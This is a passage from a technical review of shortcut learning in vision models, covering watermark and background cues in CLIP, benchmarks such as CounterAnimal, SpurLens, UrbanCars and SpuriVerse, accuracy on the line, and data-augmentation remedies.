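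Changing the training collection altered the watermark's effect on carton probability more than enlarging the collection did. Two CLIP networks share the ViT-L/14 design, but one was trained on OpenAI's collection and the other on LAION-400M, which is about the same size. The watermark raised the carton probability by 1.8 points in the OpenAI network and by 13.8 in the LAION-400M network, although both networks gained the same six pictures in accuracy. With a larger network trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many images as LAION-400M, the rise was still 12.0 points. Since both the network and the collection were larger, this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

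Later training can bring a shortcut back. The SWAG network in the table was fine-tuned on ImageNet, meaning that all its layers were trained further on ImageNet's labels, which let the whole network adapt to the watermarked cartons. A version that kept the layers fixed and trained only a final classifier on ImageNet gained 8 points on cartons instead of 18. The difference is only five pictures, but the rise in carton probability was also smaller, 12.8 points compared with 20.3.

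### Photographs chosen to mislead CLIP

ImageNet-9 and ImageNet-W test for cues that researchers noticed in ImageNet. A network trained on other images might pass both tests and still rely on shortcuts from its own training data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* and built CounterAnimal to test it.

One test set contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, sorted by background. Each animal has one common background and one less common but plausible background on which a CLIP network did noticeably worse. For example, the network recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass.

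Because the photographs are unedited, they may differ in more than their backgrounds, as images from a second hospital can. Polar bears on grass might be further from the camera, or thinner and dirtier in summer. Wang and colleagues therefore used the same photographs to test networks trained only on ImageNet. The accuracy of these networks dropped less than CLIP's, which suggests that the pictures with less common backgrounds are not simply harder for every classifier. CLIP networks with other designs and training collections also did worse on these pictures, so the effect isn't limited to the network that the researchers used to choose the backgrounds.

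The researchers picked the background pairs because a CLIP network failed on them, so the result doesn't prove that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet networks do in general. A test set chosen from the failures of an ImageNet network could favour CLIP. Each type of network should be tested for the correlations in its own training data.

Larger CLIP networks had smaller drops on CounterAnimal, as did networks trained on more carefully filtered web images. Training on more images did not reliably help. This fits the results on the carton watermark, since a larger sample of web images keeps the same correlations. Filtering can change them, although a filter that selects images that clearly match their captions would not be expected to remove polar bears on snow.

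### Newer encoders and multimodal models

Waterbirds may no longer be a demanding test for networks that start from large-scale training. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, wanted to use it to measure how well sparse autoencoders separate a spurious feature from a core one. They planned to train a simple classifier on the outputs of three pretrained encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer), switch off the autoencoder features most responsible for the spurious correlation, and compute

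score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on balanced data − original accuracy)

The score's denominator is the harm that the correlation does. Dhimoila and colleagues reported that the encoders "do not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place", so the denominator was close to zero and the score was too noisy to use. They dropped the test from their evaluation.

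This remark appears in an appendix without accuracy figures or an explanation, so it is weak evidence. It agrees with the higher starting scores on Waterbirds in recent work, such as the 81.6% worst-group accuracy of the ConvNeXt that Alshami and colleagues used. A pretrained encoder may already represent birds so clearly that a simple classifier gains little from using the background. However, Joseph and colleagues' CLIP network scored only 22.4% on its worst group before repair. That network compared each picture with short phrases instead of using a classifier trained on labelled birds, so the poor score could reflect badly matched phrases as well as reliance on backgrounds.

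Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, also consider Waterbirds too easy for multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They searched for cues in more varied photographs. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 things that often appear near it, and an object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly each of these was present. The researchers then asked the model under test whether it could see the object, and compared its answers for the photographs at the two ends of the ranking:

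recognition gap = share of "yes" answers with the cue − share without it

All the photographs in this comparison contain the object. A second comparison uses photographs without it, where every "yes" is a hallucination.

On COCO's everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the spurious cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. It also hallucinated objects 26 times as often with the cue as without it. Llama 3.2 recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. Both models date from 2024, but the researchers also tested Qwen-3.5-9B, from 2026, and report significant reliance on spurious cues in every model they evaluated.

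The reported gaps are probably too large, because Hosseini and colleagues report the cue with the largest gap for each object, and the largest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. Their comparison with a random baseline suggests that the gaps aren't due to chance alone. Photographs without the cue could also show the object less clearly, which would lower recognition even if the model didn't rely on the cue. The hallucinations are more convincing evidence, because there is no object whose size or visibility could differ. When the researchers deleted the parts of the input that covered an object, the models still often reported it as present.

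Adding a warning about the cue to the question made no meaningful difference. The researchers also found the bias when they examined the vision encoder alone, so the language part of the system can't be the only source. Large-scale training has therefore made an old benchmark easier without removing models' reliance on context, which the benchmark was meant to measure.

### Accuracy on the line

Many OOD benchmarks test a classifier on drawings after training it on photographs, or on pictures from a camera in a new location, without targeting a particular cue. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) combined seven such datasets into a suite called DomainBed. They compared nine training methods, including standard training and methods designed to cope with new kinds of image, under the same conditions. When carefully implemented, standard training matched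 the best results on every dataset.

Researchers had also noticed that networks with higher accuracy on an ordinary test usually have higher accuracy on the shifted one. If each network is a point on a graph, with ordinary accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other, the points lie close to a rising straight line. This pattern is known as *accuracy on the line*. A formal version, which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, take from earlier work, requires that for every network

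| Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) − a × Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) | ≤ ε

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a small gain in accuracy is harder to achieve. It converts 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2. The line has slope a, and ε is the greatest distance from it that the definition allows. When a is positive, higher ordinary accuracy goes with higher OOD accuracy.

Many people took this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. A network that relies on a shortcut should score higher on the ordinary test and lower on the shifted one, so its point should fall below the line. If hardly any points do, it seems that developers can improve accuracy on the ordinary test and expect accuracy on the shifted test to improve too.

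### Benchmarks without the harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the pattern reflects the choice of test images. A shifted test exposes a shortcut only if the shift makes the shortcut harmful. For this to happen, according to a related workshop paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the spurious correlation must reverse in the shifted images or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

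The two imaginary bird classifiers from the beginning show what "sufficiently" means. On an ordinary test, the one that uses only the background scored 95%, and the one that uses only the bird scored 92%. Suppose that the share of matching backgrounds falls from 95% to 93% in a shifted test. The spurious correlation is weaker, but the background classifier still beats the bird classifier by 93% to 92%. Anyone comparing the two would see accuracy on the line and choose the background classifier. The order reverses only when fewer than 92% of backgrounds match. If 80% match, the background classifier scores 80%, and if 5% match, it scores 5%.

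Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a test meets their full conditions. A benchmark where the pattern holds therefore does not meet them, and they call such a benchmark *misspecified* for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They found the pattern in most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and from WILDS, a suite built from real applications. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they recommend choosing benchmarks without the pattern and not averaging results across datasets, since an average can hide the few that test for shortcuts. They also suggest looking for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

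Lynch and colleagues had made a similar criticism of individual benchmarks. In the WILDS satellite photographs, the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, which a network could use as a shortcut. But the main difference in the test images is that they were taken several years later. The link between region and label doesn't reverse, so a network that used the region to guess the label could still do well.

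A misspecified benchmark can be useful for other purposes. A developer whose classifier must work on both sketches and photographs needs to test it on sketches, regardless of any shortcuts. *OoD-Bench* (2021) separates this purpose from testing for shortcuts by distinguishing *diversity shift*, where the test images contain features absent from training, from *correlation shift*, where the link between a feature and the label changes. A method can do well on one and fail on the other. Results also varied among datasets with a correlation shift. Invariant risk minimisation had the best accuracy of the methods tested on coloured digits, where colour is the shortcut, but did no better than standard training on two other datasets.

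A benchmark without accuracy on the line might also be a poor test for shortcuts, because something other than shortcuts could have broken the linear trend.

### Failures hidden in the average

Some researchers doubt that the pattern is as general as it looks, even on existing benchmarks. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases where networks with better ordinary accuracy had worse OOD accuracy. The networks differed in their random starting points and training time. The paper suggests that earlier studies may have missed the inverse pattern because of how they chose their networks.

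Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues instead divided up the test images. They trained hundreds or thousands of networks for each dataset and recorded which images each one classified correctly. Their program, OODSelect, then looks for a set of S test images on which better networks do worse. It gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimises

correlation(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ (S − Σ sⱼ)²

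The second term keeps the total weight close to S, so the program can't succeed by choosing just a few odd images. For each image dataset, the table gives the largest set the program found with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | What differs in the test images | Test images | Largest inverse set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Hospital supplying the tissue slides | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
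| VLCS | Photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | Hospital supplying the tissue slides | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | Location of a wildlife camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Sketches instead of photographs and art | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

A search for an inverse correlation might find one by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one set of networks and measured the correlation on others. Random sets of images kept the usual positive correlation, and sets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero. Difficult or mislabelled images alone therefore do not explain the inverse correlation.

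In Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over all the test images and −0.77 over a chosen set of 1,000. The chosen photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while those left out looked more like the training images, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Daylight could be the shortcut, but the program only selects images and doesn't identify a cue, so confirming this would require editing the lighting.

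The chest X-rays have the largest inverse set, with 77% of the images. The correlation is −0.60 on this set, compared with 0.86 for the whole collection. The share of healthy patients was almost the same in both (39% and 38%), so label balance can't explain the difference. The correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. For the whole collection to have a positive correlation, accuracy on the other 23% of images must rise at least three times as steeply as it falls on the inverse set, so the fall may be small for most patients. But a hospital that chose the network with the best average accuracy would still tend to get slightly worse results on most of these images.

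### When noisy labels reverse the line

Mislabelled training images can also reverse the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained networks to tell low digits from high ones, with colour as a shortcut. They mislabelled a share of the training images and trained each network until it fitted every label, including the wrong ones. When 0% or 15% of the labels were wrong, networks with higher ordinary accuracy also did better on test images where colour was less informative, but at 20% or 25%, those with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

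The researchers found the same reversal in satellite photographs, using more than 400 networks and a dataset in which the region was spuriously correlated with the label. For some networks, they made half the labels noisy. Ordinary and OOD accuracy were inversely correlated among networks that had fitted all the noisy labels. The two were positively correlated among networks trained on clean labels and, less strongly, among those that stopped before fitting all the noise. In these experiments, a spurious correlation therefore did not reverse the line unless the networks also memorised wrong labels.

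The reason is close to the one that Puli and colleagues gave for their linear model. To fit a wrong label, a classifier has to use *nuisance features*, details that have nothing to do with the task. On ordinary test images their effects largely cancel out, but a shift can push many of them in the same direction. Sanyal and colleagues prove a limit for a linear classifier that uses n nuisance features. For an image that the classifier assigns to the positive class before the shift, the chance that the shift changes the answer is at least

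1 − e^−Γ, where Γ = n (τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here τ and M are the smallest and largest weights on the nuisance features, γ is how strongly the average shift pushes against those weights, σ is how much the shift varies, and C is the classifier's highest score. The proof requires C to be at most nτγ.

In an invented example, τ and M are both 0.1, γ is 0.5, σ is 1 and C is 2. If a classifier uses 50 nuisance features, Γ is 0.25 and the shift changes at least 22% of these answers. With 100 nuisance features and everything else the same, Γ is 4.5 and the minimum rises to about 99%, because the features' small effects add up under the shift.

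More training data can make OOD accuracy worse when a fixed share of labels is wrong, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels and the classifier must use more nuisance features to fit them. In a simulation with a linear classifier, Sanyal and colleagues increased the training set from about 180 examples to 360. With clean labels, both ordinary and OOD accuracy rose. With noisy labels, ordinary accuracy still rose, but OOD accuracy fell.

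A simulation with a few hundred examples can't predict what happens with billions of web images, and the inverse pattern depended on fitting every wrong label. Web captions are often wrong, but a network that passes over a huge collection only a few times may never memorise the errors. The result applies more directly to a developer who fine-tunes a network on a small, carelessly labelled collection until it makes no training errors. In that case, ordinary accuracy could improve with every new batch of images while accuracy in use declines.

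## Experiments with data augmentation

Extra training images help little if they repeat the spurious correlation in the old ones, so an augmentation has to break the link between the cue and the label. For SPIRE, Plumb and colleagues first diagnosed a trained model and used the results to choose their image edits. With most augmentations, developers skip the diagnosis and rely on what they already suspect. Crops and colour changes require almost no assumptions about the cue. Developers who use style transfer or background swaps have to assume what type of cue it is, and those who use a generative model have to describe the cue in words.

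| Change to the training images | What becomes less informative | What stays linked to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Position and size | Background, texture, colour |
| Colour change | Exact colour and brightness | Shape, texture, kind of background |
| Erasing a random square (Cutout) | Whatever the square covers | Cues elsewhere in the image or spread across it |
| Mixing two images and their labels (Mixup, CutMix) | No particular cue | Nearly every cue |
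| Style transfer | Texture and local colour | Outlines, including those of a watermark |
| Background swap | The surroundings | Cues on the object or printed over it |
| Edit by a generative model | The cue it is told to change, if the edit works | Everything else |

### Crops, erasures and mixed images

Mixup blends two whole images and blends their labels in the same proportion. If it combines a waterbird on water with a landbird on land in equal parts, the new label is half "waterbird" and half "landbird". The new background is also half water and half land, so it predicts the label as well as before. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights their labels by area, so a patch of lake from a waterbird image counts towards "waterbird" even if it contains no bird.

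*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* tested these methods, as well as Cutout and AugMix, on ImageNet. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of one image. The table gives two measures from the shifted test sets: the rise in accuracy on cartons when a watermark covers the image, and the accuracy lost when an object is placed on a background from a random class. The researchers measured ResNet-50 networks trained throughout with each augmentation, and others in which they retrained only the last layer.

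| Augmentation | Ordinary accuracy, whole network | Carton gain, whole network | Carton gain, last layer only | Background gap, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 40 | 30 | 5.19 |
| Mixup | 76.1% | 38 | 34 | 5.60 |
| CutMix | 78.5% | 22 | 32 | 5.65 |
| Cutout | 77.0% | 32 | 32 | 5.35 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 36 | 38 | 5.85 |

No augmentation removed the reliance on watermarks. The researchers also conclude from the last two columns that generic augmentations increase reliance on some shortcuts, but the differences are tiny. A two-point difference on cartons amounts to a single photograph, and the background gaps grew by less than 0.7 points. CutMix had opposite effects in the two settings, nearly halving the carton gain when used to train the whole network but not when used to train only the last layer. Stronger evidence of harm comes from UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted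 shortcuts.

### Classes that lose when the average rises

Generic augmentation can also harm particular classes while raising average accuracy. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, reported that adding random crops to a ResNet-50's training lowered its accuracy on ImageNet's "barn spider" class from 68% to 46%. A cropped image keeps its label even when the crop removes the features that distinguish its class from similar ones, so cropping at a strength that suits most classes can be too strong for a few.

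*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko et al., 2023) examines cases where augmentation lowers a network's accuracy on some classes. Most of the affected classes were ambiguous, differed from another class only in fine detail, or tended to appear in the same photographs as another class. Many of the accuracy losses disappeared when the researchers used labels that allow several correct answers per image, because the augmentation had mainly changed which of two acceptable labels the network predicted. Other losses were real mistakes, and adjusting the augmentation for the affected classes reduced them.

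These losses can occur without a shortcut, because an edit that preserves the label for one class may not preserve it for another. This is a milder form of the problem of false accepts.

### Style transfer and the texture shortcut

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt to remove a whole type of cue, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*. They tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When a standard ResNet-50 answered with either the shape's label or the texture's, it chose the shape 22% of the time. They then repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which kept the outlines but made texture useless for predicting the label. A network trained on this collection, Stylized ImageNet, chose the shape 81% of the time.

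A network trained to rely on shape can still use shortcuts that have a shape, such as watermarks. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet rose 52 points on cartons when a watermark was present, compared with 40 for the standard network. The stylized network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was only 60.1%. The larger gain is probably because style transfer keeps a watermark's strokes visible and can make them stand out more.

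The same researchers also compared three targeted augmentations by retraining only the last layer. One transferred styles, one replaced backgrounds, and one added watermarks to random images. Their own method, shown in the last row of the table, combines all three. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renderings of ImageNet objects. The two middle columns give the accuracy lost relative to ordinary photographs.

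| Augmentation | Carton gain | Lost on stylised images | Lost on ImageNet-R | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 69.4 | 56.2 | 5.19 |
| Style transfer | 36 | 64.0 | 53.2 | 5.66 |
| Background swap | 36 | 68.4 | 54.5 | 4.67 |
| Watermarks | 14 | 69.3 | 56.2 | 5.34 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 10 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 3.82 |

Each augmentation helped most with the cue it targeted. The evidence that augmentations did harm on other cues is weaker, since the rise from 30 to 36 on cartons comes from three photographs. Even on stylised images, style transfer improved accuracy only slightly, from about 7% to 12%, perhaps because a new last layer can use only the features that the frozen network already computes.

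Results for CLIP suggest that "texture" covers more than one weakness. A large CLIP network lost only 6.3 points on artistic renderings, compared with 53.2 for a similar network trained on ImageNet alone. On stylised photographs, the two lost almost the same amount, 61.3 and 61.4 points. The web images used to train CLIP presumably included many drawings and paintings but few photographs repainted by a program. Style transfer also destroys fine detail, so it is unclear how much of the drop on stylised images comes from reliance on texture.

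### UrbanCars and its two shortcuts

UrbanCars, also from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, tests two shortcuts at once. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The researchers pasted each car onto either an urban background, such as an alley or crosswalk, or a country one, such as a forest or field road. They also pasted an object to the right of the car, either an urban one, such as a fireplug or stop sign, or a country one, such as a cow or horse.

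In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The test set has equal numbers of every combination. Alavi later rebuilt the dataset with the official generator, using 4,000 training images per class, so only about ten training images per class have neither cue matching the car. In that version, each gap in the table below is measured on 250 test images, so one image changes a gap by 0.4 points.

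The researchers measure reliance on each cue as

gap = ordinary accuracy − accuracy on images where that cue doesn't match the car

The background gap covers images where only the background is mismatched, the object gap covers those where only the object is, and a third gap covers those where both are. Ordinary accuracy weights the groups by their frequency in the training data.

| Method | Gap with both reversed | Background gap | Object gap | Ordinary accuracy |
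|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.2 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 97.6% |
| Mixup | 61.8 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 98.3% |
| CutMix | 86.5 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 96.6% |
| Cutout | 71.4 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 97.8% |
| AugMix | 70.2 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 98.2% |
| CF+F, an augmentation that edits suspected cues | 19.4 | 16.0 | −0.4 | 96.8% |
| JTT, groups inferred after one pass | 40.1 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 95.9% |
| JTT, groups inferred after two passes | 52.1 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 94.6% |
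| EIIL, groups inferred after one pass | 44.9 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 95.5% |
| EIIL, groups inferred after two passes | 49.6 | 21.5 | 6.8 | 95.5% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 56.5 | 4.2 | 26.9 | 96.0% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 54.9 | 31.4 | 0.5 | 95.7% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 16.4 | 10.9 | 3.6 | 91.6% |
| Last-layer ensemble | 5.9 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 96.7% |

CutMix tripled the background gap and more than halved the object gap. CutMix divides labels by area, and a car's surroundings fill most of the picture, so most of the label goes to the surroundings. This could explain the result but doesn't prove the cause. The changes under Cutout and AugMix involve only a few photographs and could be due to chance.

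Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) trains the network on the group where it currently does worst. With labels for only one cue, it closed that cue's gap but more than doubled the other cue's gap. SUBG, which uses group labels to balance the training data, had the same effect more strongly. With object labels alone, its background gap rose from about 15 points to 60.2. With both labels, both gaps were small, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 71.1%, presumably because balancing all the groups leaves very few images.

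JTT and EIIL try to avoid labels by guessing the groups with a partly trained network, so the result depends on when that network stops training. After one pass through the data, the standard network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. Groups inferred after the first pass mainly correct for the background, while those inferred after the second correct more for the object. Two similar methods, LfF and DebiAN, did no better. LfF narrowed the background gap but widened the object gap to 18.4 points, and DebiAN hardly changed either gap.

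Even for the methods that train without labels, the researchers used worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set to decide when to stop training.

### The last-layer ensemble

The researchers' own remedy gives each augmentation its own final layer, because they suspected that augmentations aimed at different cues interfere with each other. All the final layers share one network underneath. Each sees images with only one kind of alteration, and one sees unaltered images. A further layer learns to recognise which alteration an image resembles, and its estimates determine how much each final layer counts:

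class score = Σ_d P(alteration d | image) × class score from layer d

A stylised-looking image is therefore classified mostly by the layer trained on stylised images. On UrbanCars, where the alterations swapped backgrounds and objects between classes, this method reduced all three gaps to under 6 points. On ImageNet, it cut the carton gain to 10 points, compared with 18 for a single last layer trained on all the alterations. Averaging the separate layers equally left the gain at 36 points, so choosing between them for each image matters.

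This method needs no group labels for training, but someone has to name every type of cue and supply an alteration for it. An ensemble may also be necessary only for some augmentations. Alavi trained one ordinary network on UrbanCars images with backgrounds and objects both swapped at random, and it reached gaps of 0.5, 2.1 and −0.5 points with 97.3% ordinary accuracy. The two groups of experiments used different training settings, so the small differences from the ensemble mean little. Still, swapping backgrounds evidently doesn't interfere with swapping objects. Style transfer and watermarks may be harder to combine, especially when only the last layer can adapt.

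### Four and eight shortcuts on small images

By planting several shortcuts, researchers can systematically vary which ones the augmentation covers. Alavi did this with photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. He added a patch in one corner, a colour tint, a coloured border and a faint pattern of stripes, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. To cover a shortcut, he randomised it in every training image. Because a program drew the shortcuts, he could produce every test picture with all 16 combinations of matching and reversed shortcuts.

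A network trained in the standard way scored 99.2% on the ordinary test and 0% when all four shortcuts were reversed. Covering all four raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, but covering only some of them lowered accuracy in some groups. In groups where one shortcut matched the label and another, uncovered shortcut was reversed, covering the matching one lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average. The additive rule predicts these losses, and it gave the right direction for 97.6% of the statistically significant changes.

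The next experiment added four more shortcuts, called "new" in the table: a second corner patch, a central mark, a coloured stripe and a small checkerboard. Alavi tested networks on 15 combinations in which some or all of the new shortcuts were reversed while the original four still matched.

| Shortcuts covered | Ordinary accuracy | Only original four reversed | Only new four reversed | Worst group |
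|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 98.0% | 89.7% | 0% |
| Original four | 99.2% | 100% | 47.3% | 0% |
| New four | 98.7% | 48.6% | 100% | 0% |
| All eight | 72.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 68.6% |

Covering half of the shortcuts solved the problem completely for that half but made it much worse for the other. The figure of 47.3% is close to what a simple vote would give if the network now ignored the animal and weighted the four uncovered shortcuts almost equally. It would be right in the four combinations with one reversed shortcut and wrong in the five with three or four. The six combinations with two reversed shortcuts form three opposite pairs, and the network would get one of each pair right, for a total of 7 out of 15, or 47%.

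The experiment is strong evidence that training a network to ignore some shortcuts does not teach it to ignore others. The shortcuts that the augmentation did not cover still predicted the label in training, so using them still helped the network fit the training data. A developer who tested only for the original four shortcuts would have seen a perfect score.

Finding all eight shortcuts also depended on how the search measured each one's effect. Randomising one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of the standard network's predictions, because the other seven outweighed it. A search based on changed predictions found nothing in three of five runs. A search based on changes in the network's score found all eight in every run, and training on its findings gave 71.2% worst-group accuracy and 74.7% ordinary accuracy.

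### What full coverage costs

Ordinary accuracy fell from 99.9% to about 73% because most of the original score came from the shortcuts. Without them, a small network trained from scratch on 8,000 tiny pictures can tell cats from dogs only about 73% of the time. The network now misclassifies some images it used to get right, because the shortcuts had led it to the correct label even where it misjudged the animal. Whether a developer should accept that loss depends on whether the shortcuts will still match the label in use.

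The drawback was much smaller on bird photographs with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a second shortcut, a semi-transparent watermark that matched the label in 90% of training images.

| Shortcuts covered | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | — | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | — | 85.8% |
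| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Covering only one shortcut again lowered accuracy on images where the other was reversed, this time by 4 to 6 points. With both covered, ordinary accuracy was 98.5%, slightly below the standard network's 98.9%.

The results differ because the networks differ in how well they can represent the animal. When Alavi kept the standard bird network fixed and retrained only its last layer on edited images, worst-group accuracy reached 95.7%. The same procedure reached only 19% on the four-shortcut CIFAR network. That network had never learned features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the new last layer had none to use. This is direct evidence for the earlier caution that covering shortcuts helps little if the network hasn't learned the core feature.

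Larger networks with more pretraining did better after standard training, but they still improved when augmentation covered both shortcuts. Across six networks, worst-group accuracy ranged from 54.7% for a small ResNet to 85.4% for a large CLIP network after standard training, and from 97.1% to 99.4% with both shortcuts covered.

### Edits by generative models

The preceding experiments could use exact edits only because the researchers had assembled the images from separate layers. For ordinary photographs, a generative model has to change the background or remove the watermark. Alavi tested a pipeline that also looks for the shortcuts. It compares images that the classifier gets wrong or barely gets right with those it is most confident about. One model writes captions for both sets, and another turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that one class tends to appear in "waterfront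 scenes".

An image editor then adds or removes the suspected feature. The pipeline uses the edit in training if it changes the classifier's score more than comparable irrelevant edits do and an automatic audit finds that the object is still present. In the comparison with exact edits, a language model instead matched each hypothesis to an edit in the benchmark's own list, so it only had to choose the right edit, not create it. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes an easier and a harder version of Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues' dataset of dog breeds. Neither Spawrious nor CelebA allows exact edits.

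| Dataset | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermarks | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | — |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | — |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | — |

Training on generated edits improved on standard training for five of the six datasets but performed far worse than training on exact edits, mainly because the editor often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the true background, though this range somewhat understates the editor's success because some edits had another purpose, such as adding a sailboat. In a pilot test, none of the three editors could reliably add or remove a watermark. Damage to the object was much rarer, affecting at most 0.3% of the edited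 training images.

The object stayed unchanged mainly because the pipeline protected it with a mask. In the same pilot, an editor without a mask redrew the object in 75% to 81% of its edits. The vision-language model checking the edits accepted many of these, and on UrbanCars, 81% of the edits it accepted had altered the car. Automatic checking is therefore a poor substitute for restricting what the editor can change.

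Incomplete edits can also make a classifier rely less on one cue and more on another. In a set of UrbanCars runs that used the same generated images, the object gap shrank from 10.1 to 2.8 points, but the background gap grew from 8.3 to 12.1. Repainting the scenery usually removed or replaced the cow or fireplug, but the new scenery was often the same type as the old.

The pipeline is more limited on CelebA, where gender is the shortcut for blond hair, because an editor can't easily change a person's gender without changing the hair. In two of three runs, the audit rejected every proposed edit, so the pipeline returned the standard network. In the third, the audit kept edits to beards and to a sports stadium, and worst-group accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits.

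Alavi also tried an approach that assumes even less, in which a second network learns to make the edits that most change the classifier's predictions. That network mostly learned to paint over the object. CLIP, used to check that the object was intact, still accepted 79% to 92% of the edits that had altered it. With a perfect checker, the network found almost no useful edits, and training on its images was never clearly better than standard training, so a person or another system still has to suggest which features to change.

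### Fine-tuning on many kinds of shortcut

The CIFAR result doesn't show whether a much more varied set of examples could teach models to check the whole scene as a general habit. Yang, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in sunshine, and a model may answer that the weather is rainy.

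To build the SpuriVerse benchmark, the researchers started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these cases, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept a question if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 correlations, each with one original photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the cue.

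The best of 15 models released between 2023 and 2025 scored 35.0% on the original photographs, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 68% and 85% on other questions from the same sources. Part of this difference arises because the original questions were all ones that GPT-4o had failed. The models share many of GPT-4o's mistakes, but the benchmark does not measure how often such mistakes occur. Some of its categories, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, are broader than the usual meaning of a shortcut.

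The researchers then fine-tuned two models and tested them on original photographs containing correlations that were not in the fine-tuning data. The table shows the models' accuracy on these photographs and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen correlations | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
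| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |
| Original photographs with misleading cues | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Generated pictures with misleading cues | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

The gain from 35.2% to 78.4% is evidence of transfer, because the tested correlations are new and fine-tuning on ordinary questions did not help Qwen. But a model could improve a lot on this test without analyzing the scene more carefully. The answer suggested by a misleading cue is always wrong, so a model can learn to avoid it. If every question has either two or four options, the random-guessing score of 40.7% implies that about 63% have two. A model that only ruled out the suggested answer and guessed among the rest would then score about 75%.

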